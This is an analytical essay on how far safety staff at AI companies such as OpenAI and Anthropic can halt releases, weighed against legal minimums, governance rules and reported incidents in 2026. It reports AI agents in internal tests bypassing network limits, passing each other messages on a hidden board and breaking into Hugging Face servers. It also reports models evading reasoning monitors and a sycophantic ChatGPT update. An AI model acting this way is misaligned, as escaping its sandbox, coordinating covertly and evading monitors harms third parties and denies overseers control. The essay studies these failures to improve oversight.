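The dates might help separate these causes. If the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, it began around September 20, several days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI would then have stopped training before the bad news came out, which favors an internal cause. But Condon placed the decision on September 25, after the news was out, which would mean the pause lasted less than a week.

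Safety staff probably supplied the evidence, and the events of September 2026 made executives more willing to act on it. Without people testing for deception, OpenAI might have released the model without knowing what was wrong with it. But Premise 4 holds only if the same findings would also stop a release in a quiet month with a rival about to launch, and the September events can't show whether they would.

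### Risk reports and public admissions

Companies also go beyond the law when they publish information they could have withheld. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, while SB 53 requires only summaries. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acting against its developers' intentions could do great harm, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months and led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

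The skeptical blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot in its report that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He thought better of the company as a result, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst. Such admissions are awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that summer. Safety staff presumably wrote much of the report, since few other employees could have.

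Anthropic let outsiders criticize its reports too. In the spring, METR (2026) found that the first risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the second report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it but did neither, and they didn't change any of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

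Disclosures of test incidents are harder to credit to safety staff, because a company that expects to be found out does better by disclosing first, whatever its safety staff think. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems. California's reporting duty probably didn't apply if nobody was hurt, but a website's owner or a third-party evaluator may notice a break-in. Transluce, one such evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

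### Keeping the models' reasoning readable

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety staff can read this text, called the chain of thought, or have a second model check it for signs that the first plans to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this ability. A model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good if its training rewards that, and future models might not reason in words at all. The researchers came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from outside institutes. They asked developers to measure how well they could monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

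Of these cases, this one offers the strongest evidence that safety researchers brought the practice about, because they wrote the proposal and probably few customers were asking for it. Some companies' practice is consistent with the proposal. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its work to preserve this kind of monitoring and published the unflattering result that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors when testers told them to try.

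It is difficult to judge how much companies give up by doing more than the law requires. They give up fairly little by publishing test results. They would give up much more by refusing a training method that made a model much stronger but its reasoning unreadable, and outsiders have no easy way to find out whether a company has ever refused one.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to stop

Companies can also give up above-floor practice. Anthropic had promised to halt development of its models if it couldn't control their risks. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks binding, it removed the promise. Its argument went roughly as follows:

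1. If Anthropic stops, its less cautious rivals will carry on.
2. Dangerous models will therefore arrive at about the same time anyway.
3. Anthropic will have fallen behind, so it will have less influence over the industry and less ability to study the most capable models.
4. A pause by Anthropic alone would therefore make the world less safe.

The revised framework still provided for a delay, but in narrower circumstances. According to *Time*, Anthropic's leaders would have to believe both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The revision also introduced the risk reports, so Anthropic took on new duties to explain itself while giving up a promise about what it would do.

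Anthropic's reasons aren't obviously a cover for commercial ones, and some safety staff may well accept them. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses people (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic*, 2026). Someone can believe this and still want Anthropic to stay in the lead.

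This complicates premise 2. Safety staff may want the whole industry to do far more than the law requires without wanting their own employer to pause alone. In that case, executives wouldn't need to overrule them when a pause became expensive, because the staff wouldn't be asking for one.

Critics answer that every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing because it believed no one else would act responsibly. Stelling and colleagues had found the same problem in several written frameworks. These measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing reckless. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable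 safeguards.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different objection, telling *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. Engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage on the space shuttle in much the same way. Anthropic removed its firm limit as its models were becoming more dangerous.

OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that a leading company can stop briefly on its own. But that is very different from an open-ended halt while rivals catch up, which Anthropic's old promise might have required. In August, Anthropic said that no pause was necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

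Anthropic has since acted consistently with its argument. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Altman matched that commitment the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run xAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. Lau and colleagues report that four paying users of AI chatbots then filed a proposed class action alleging that a coordinated slowdown violated antitrust law. A company that won't slow down alone may therefore be sued if it coordinates a slowdown with others.

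### How the August risk report understated Anthropic's acceleration

One danger Anthropic tracks is that AI will speed up AI research until models improve faster than people can test them. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version it gave METR, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have told readers more.

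In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, November 5, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could still publish its main conclusions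 and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR a private report and letting METR publish a disagreement, since American law required neither. But the version the public got was less frank and more reassuring than the one people inside the company had written. Something similar happened in 1985, when the summary for NASA headquarters left out Thiokol's warning about cold.

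SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company whose central estimate was just under two could probably defend saying "not yet". The law therefore probably didn't require the correction, which came from an outside evaluator that Anthropic had chosen to let in.

### Comparing companies under the same law

Stelling and colleagues found large differences in what AI companies promise. If the law alone determined what companies do, those under the same law would behave alike. The researchers scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions. The researchers gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%,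 and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", which takes the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on outside audits and 10% on risk thresholds, while another scores 20% and 60%. With equal weights, their averages are 45% and 40%, but the peer ceiling is 70%. For the twelve real frameworks the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score, so the typical company could improve a great deal by copying what other companies already do.

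Two other ratings cover the best-known companies. SaferAI, which produced the framework study, published an earlier set of framework ratings in July 2025. The *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers conduct more broadly. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The table also shows which companies took part in a voluntary assessment of the danger from AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

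| Company | SaferAI framework rating, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | METR exercise, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | Took part |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Took part |
| Meta | 22% | D | Took part |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Took part (as Google) |
| xAI | 18% | D | Not a participant |

The same companies are at the top and bottom of both ratings, but the order in the middle differs. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework and lower on its wider conduct. Meta also declined to sign Europe's code of practice, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and xAI train frontier models under the same laws as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the law allows companies to differ considerably.

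It doesn't follow that safety staff made the difference. Anthropic's founders set out to build a cautious company, so the caution may have come first, as with the cautious banks that appointed senior risk officers. Customers may matter too, because a company that sells mainly to banks and hospitals has more reason to look careful than one that sells to individuals. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that such commitments may not reflect what a company does.

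Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve. Two months later it withdrew its promise to halt. It had the same founders and presumably much the same safety staff, but its models were more capable and its rivals were close behind. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company with strong safety staff can still weaken a commitment once keeping it might hurt the business.

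Stelling and colleagues found that commitments at other companies also appeared to have weakened, often without a clear justification. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on whether a company has a dedicated executive responsible for risk, while the median score was zero.

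## Who inside an AI company can stop a release

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models that American law would have let them release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Executives backed both decisions, so these cases are not enough to support premise 3, which has to hold even when executives would rather go ahead with a release.

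### Four powers, and the right to go to the board

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday, and on Wednesday its safety team finds that the model hides failed tasks from users. What the team can do about it depends on which power it has:

- **Advice.** The team can tell the chief executive that the release is a mistake. She can ignore the advice, and she never had to ask for it.
- **Consultation.** She must hear from the team before she decides. If she hasn't by Friday, the release waits, but once she has, she can release the model anyway.
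- **Required approval.** The release needs the team's signature. If the team is still investigating on Friday, the model stays where it is.
- **Veto.** The release goes ahead unless the team orders a stop. If the team is still investigating on Friday and gives no order, the model goes out.

A required approval guards against dangers that nobody has had time to study, whereas a veto only works if somebody has noticed the problem and is willing to act on it. But a veto can also cover things that need no approval, such as a training run already under way. Neither does much good if someone else can easily override it.

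Employees may also have the right to take a disagreement to the board of directors, which can overrule the chief executive. This right is much more useful if the release has to wait for the board's answer, because otherwise the company could go ahead before the board meets.

Formal power also depends on who employs the person holding it. Boeing's authorized engineers could refuse to approve parts of the 737 MAX, but Boeing set their pay.

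### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the chief executive, or someone he designates, decide whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the test results and planned safeguards and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards, but the executives can reject any of its recommendations.

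The group doesn't have a firm right to be consulted either. OpenAI's leaders can decide without its participation, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster". This rule is defensible because a group that could delay a release by never finishing its review would have a veto in practice. But it also lets an executive skip a review that looks likely to go badly. The executives also appoint the group's members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms.

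The board has a veto. It can reverse a decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, described the committee as having authority to delay launches over safety concerns. But the directors have to know there is something to review, and the framework gives the advisory group no right of its own to bring them a disagreement.

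OpenAI has promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It has also promised to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. The framework's governance rules don't require an executive who overrules the group to record why, or to tell the public that it happened.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of any model that reaches the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if no one objects to the model. But executives have the final say on whether a model has reached that level, and they can change the framework. The timing of the August 2026 rewrite looks less suspicious because OpenAI had already written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level.

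### Anthropic

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer together decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its development and release plans can go ahead. The officer is an employee who runs the policy and whose duties include approving decisions about developing and releasing models.

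This looks like a required approval, which gives the officer more power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer before a release, the officer has little power to stop it.

The board normally learns of these decisions afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can elect directors and are meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. Both must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. For example, if a new model could help someone make a weapon, but two rivals already sell models that are just as helpful, Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little danger. The chief executive and the officer can't accept that argument on their own.

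This check is well placed, because Anthropic used a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to halt development. But someone first has to judge that the comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't assign that judgment to anyone.

In April 2026, the trust also gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. The board decides on changes to the policy itself, and the trust only has to be consulted.

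Objections have a better chance of reaching the board at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff comment on each risk report, and the board and the trust receive those comments along with the decision. The chief executive doesn't have to answer the comments or make them public.

Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. Reporting doesn't help a researcher who thinks a release follows the policy but is still reckless, because there is no breach to report.

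### What these rules leave out

Both companies wrote separate documents to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. OpenAI's SB 53 document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and refers readers to the older framework for more detail on release decisions. If Anthropic released a model without an approval that its voluntary policy requires, California might have no case unless Anthropic's SB 53 documents also require that approval.

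The power to stop a release also doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous before release. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and testing, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A veto over training would not have helped much in May, because nobody yet knew of a reason to use it.

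Outsiders learn little about how companies control internal use of their models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 requires companies to summarize the risk from internal use but doesn't specify what they must disclose about it. They suggest that companies disclose which internal uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access, and how they plan to respond to worrying behavior.

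### The "Who Can Say No?" test

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to tell whether a company has really explained who can stop it. The answer must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else could check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
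- a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done either.

They treat an answer that lacks any of the four as no answer. They also warn against using the number of stops as a score, since many stops might mean the company was careless earlier. They think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed before anyone needed to order a stop.

The table applies the test to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents and to what the companies did in autumn 2026.

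| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Chief executive or an unnamed delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, by title |
| Date | April 15, 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | July 8, 2026 |
| Number | Framework promises no count of challenged or changed decisions | Policy promises no such count |
| Stop | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, September 2026 | Paused general release of new advanced models, November 2026 |

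On a strict reading, both companies fail because neither has committed to publishing a number. The missing names matter less because the chief executives are publicly known. However, OpenAI's rule would let an unnamed delegate approve a release.

The decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models each support premise 3, but less strongly than they appear to, because neither case shows that safety staff could have stopped a chief executive who disagreed with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives accepted and acted on concerns its researchers had raised. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the pause covers releasing models but not building them.

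The White House accord containing Google's promises has a date and calls for an oversight team, an auditor and a board committee, but it doesn't give any named person the authority to stop a release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September call to slow down but said the details still needed work.

The test measures how easily an answer can be checked, not how safe the company is. A company could pass by naming a chief executive who had stopped one minor product and approved everything else. Three of the four people who wrote the paper disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they have an interest in companies keeping records of them.

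### Did OpenAI break up its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

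OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that different people are in charge of different dangers. They disagree mainly about whether those people still make up a team. It is also unclear whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all of the dangers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness separately from the Head of Safety Systems, but the spokesperson mentioned only Jain.

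Like the privacy staff whom leading companies placed in their business units, safety staff who are spread through other teams can raise a problem early, and they know the engineers who would have to fix it.

The main loss is that nobody may see how dangers combine. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would make every other danger harder to track. A cybersecurity specialist might find the hacking ability tolerable and a colleague might find the independence tolerable, with neither responsible for judging the two together.

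Dispersed staff may also lose their independence. If a safety researcher's manager is responsible for the launch date, the researcher has to raise objections with the person who decides on their promotion. The researcher may also come to accept the same warning signs as the rest of the team, as happened with the shuttle's O-rings. OpenAI's arrangement may avoid some of this, because the company says its safety leaders report to Jain, not to the heads of products.

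A company could get most of the benefits of both embedded researchers and a central safety group by placing researchers in product teams while the central group sets their pay and combines their findings. That would cost more than either arrangement alone, so a company trying to streamline could easily cut it.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, as Amodei (2026) had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with several other organizations. To ensure independence, Anthropic requires, among other conditions,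 that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

A company can choose which test results an ordinary outside reviewer sees, but it is much harder to hide an awkward result from someone who can read internal documents and question staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders need this access because much of the important information is legitimately confidential. They want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. An auditor who saw both the advisory group's recommendations and the executives' decisions could tell whether executives often overruled their experts.

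But evaluators with full access may still have no power to intervene. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, and Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that it lacks three things that make bank supervision work. Banks can't cut off a supervisor's pay over a disagreement. Supervisors have a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. Finally, they can act, for example by freezing a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

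Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report, and then it goes to the board and the trust. When the policy calls for an external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. They may well find a serious mistake, but only after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, which would make the reviews more useful.

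Rosenbacke and colleagues propose adding a stop to the contract that gives evaluators access. It would cover a short, published list of actions: very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. All the companies would pay into a fund that covers the evaluators' salaries. The paper admits that a company facing a stop affecting years of work could pull out of the contract or move the work abroad, so its authors think the arrangement would eventually need legal backing.

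People who have the power to stop something may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Should safety staff have a veto?

The best argument against a staff veto is that a safety researcher could delay a release without answering for the cost to the company. A chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, including that cost. The researcher would also probably get more blame for one disaster than for ten unnecessary delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognize this problem and compare it to surgeons keeping their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

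Safety staff will also sometimes be wrong, especially when experts disagree about what makes a model too dangerous. If ten people can each veto a release, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model, together they will block about 40% of safe models, assuming they make their mistakes independently. On the same assumption, if each has an even chance of noticing a real danger, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. Both figures are too extreme for a real team because colleagues tend to share blind spots, but they show that giving everyone a veto would catch more dangerous models and also block more safe ones.

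Delaying a release can also be dangerous. A long internal dispute over Claude Mythos Preview would have left the organizations that used it to fix their software vulnerable for longer. A delay may also keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards.

These arguments are good ones against a permanent veto for every employee, but much weaker against a short stop that a few senior safety staff could order. Suppose the head of safety can delay any release for two weeks. After that, the chief executive can go ahead, but only by writing down the reasons and sending them to the board with the objection attached. The chief executive still makes the decision and answers for it. A mistaken objection delays the release by two weeks, and everyone involved would notice a pattern of mistaken objections.

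Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar rules for outside supervisors, including a short emergency stop, a fast appeal, and a published record of every override with a name and a reason. They would judge people by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not by how things turned out. That would protect an executive who made a reasonable decision that went wrong and a researcher who raised a reasonable alarm that proved false.

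A chief executive could still end a temporary stop by signing the override. But the stop would ensure that the board heard the objection before the release, which neither company's published rules guarantee today.

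## Safety warnings that AI companies set aside

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times revealed the exchange on September 29, in a story that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

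Premise 4 is that safety staff keep their power even when using it would mean the company giving up a release or a lead over its rivals. Outsiders can rarely test this, because they rarely learn why executives rejected a warning. In this case the executives gave the release date as their reason.

### The emails about monitoring

The two employees worried that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. They said the company added no security measures in response. Their warning reached executives who could act on it, but the executives rejected it.

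The law probably allowed the executives to refuse, unless OpenAI had promised closer monitoring in its framework. SB 53 sets no standard for how closely a company must monitor its own tests.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster, according to a Chinese account of the Times story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In that account, he did not deny the exchange.

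The executives may have had reasons beyond the release date. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment in which the models ran, so the executives may have thought it was enough protection. Both employees spoke anonymously, and people who leak emails choose which ones to leak. But the Times saw the messages, which are better evidence than a former employee's memory of a meeting.

According to 凤凰网, the employees said colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months and the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This doesn't establish who answered the emails, but it suggests that a safety researcher at OpenAI could persuade the chief executive without persuading the people who decided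 how to run a test.

### What staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI also missed several signs of trouble between May and July, but for different reasons. The agents in its tests were supposed to work separately and offline, but some found a way to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on what was in effect a message board. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's longer technical report.

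| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
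| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | It closed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and they connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and announced its involvement on July 21 |

By July 13 the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized its agents were responsible.

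Nobody overruled the team that saw the activity in May. The leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know that the message board existed, although one group of colleagues had seen it in May and another in June. On June 27 the on-call staff apparently could have stopped the test but judged that they didn't need to. More authority for safety staff would not have helped with either warning sign unless someone had also understood it. The June decision is more like that of the Boeing engineers who accepted an "easy fix" for MCAS than that of the managers who overruled Thiokol's engineers.

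The emails and the intrusion are probably connected through the monitoring, though. OpenAI had automated monitors for its models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the two employees had gotten better monitoring, someone might have caught the agents in time.

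That "might" reflects a good deal of uncertainty. The employees may have had other tests in mind, and the estimate is for OpenAI's monitoring in August, after the company had studied the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert did not stop the test.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for such alerts. In the most serious cases, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof at Thiokol, where the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with access to tools. So it adopted something like what the two employees had wanted, but only after an incident that it says caused significant cost and delays to its research.

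### Blaming the models or the company

In its August post, OpenAI attributed the slow response partly to weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs, and said those signs should have led it to act sooner. It didn't mention the employees' emails. Readers in August could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had failed to recognize a new kind of danger, but two employees had already warned executives about the monitoring.

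Outside investigators could not correct that impression. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the signs in May and June and the security team's first response on July 5.

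The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations, treated the intrusion mainly as a warning about the models. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* emphasized that no human directed the agents' individual steps. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

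The panel published its brief on September 21, eight days before the Times story, so it could not have considered the emails. The emails strengthen the objection considerably. Although people did not direct the agents' steps, they did decide how closely to watch them. The panel's concern still stands, because even a company with better monitoring would have to worry about agents that can evade it.

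European law also had a gap, because the AI Act's requirements that providers secure their most advanced models and report serious incidents begin only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

### Years of warnings about security

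Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about weak security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. Employees told top leaders and the board that lax controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, get sensitive information fairly easily. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

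Some people came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. No American law on frontier AI applied until 2026, when SB 53 began to require a framework that covers the security of unreleased models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that recent actions showed its program working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge doesn't show that the staff had been right about overly broad access to code, because a hidden recording device is a different danger.

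This case is some evidence that access to the board isn't enough on its own. These employees had that access, and by their account it didn't change much for several years. But there's no public record of what the directors asked management to do, and a company can spend heavily on security and still leave its staff dissatisfied.

Outside researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey was dismissive at first but later apologized, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI fixed it only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, according to 凤凰网.

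Both groups got a result fairly quickly once they had the right person's attention, and fixing a software flaw rarely delays a model. The two employees who wrote about monitoring had the executives' attention from the start, but what they asked for could slow down a release.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

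Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't warn about flattery in particular, and OpenAI doesn't say that any of them asked for a delay. The company's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Executives gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

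No law stood in the way, because neither the European duties nor SB 53 had taken effect.

This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than the emails, because postponing an update to an existing product would have cost OpenAI little. It counts more against premise 3, that staff can change what the company does. The testers failed to get even this inexpensive delay because they couldn't quantify their concern, which was also Boisjoly's problem the night before Challenger's launch.

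OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the other results looked good. It deserves credit for publishing the testers' doubts, which the public might otherwise never have heard about. But the admission was relatively easy, because users had already noticed the flattery and the company could reverse the update in a few days.

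### Earlier disputes over time and computing power

Before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to finish a new set of catastrophic-risk tests within a week to meet a date set by the company's leaders, according to the Washington Post report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The company told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. No law required the tests, and no catastrophe followed. A week may have been enough to test a model of that strength, but the schedule left the testers little room to find out if they needed longer.

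The other dispute was about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. No law required the promise or made it enforceable.

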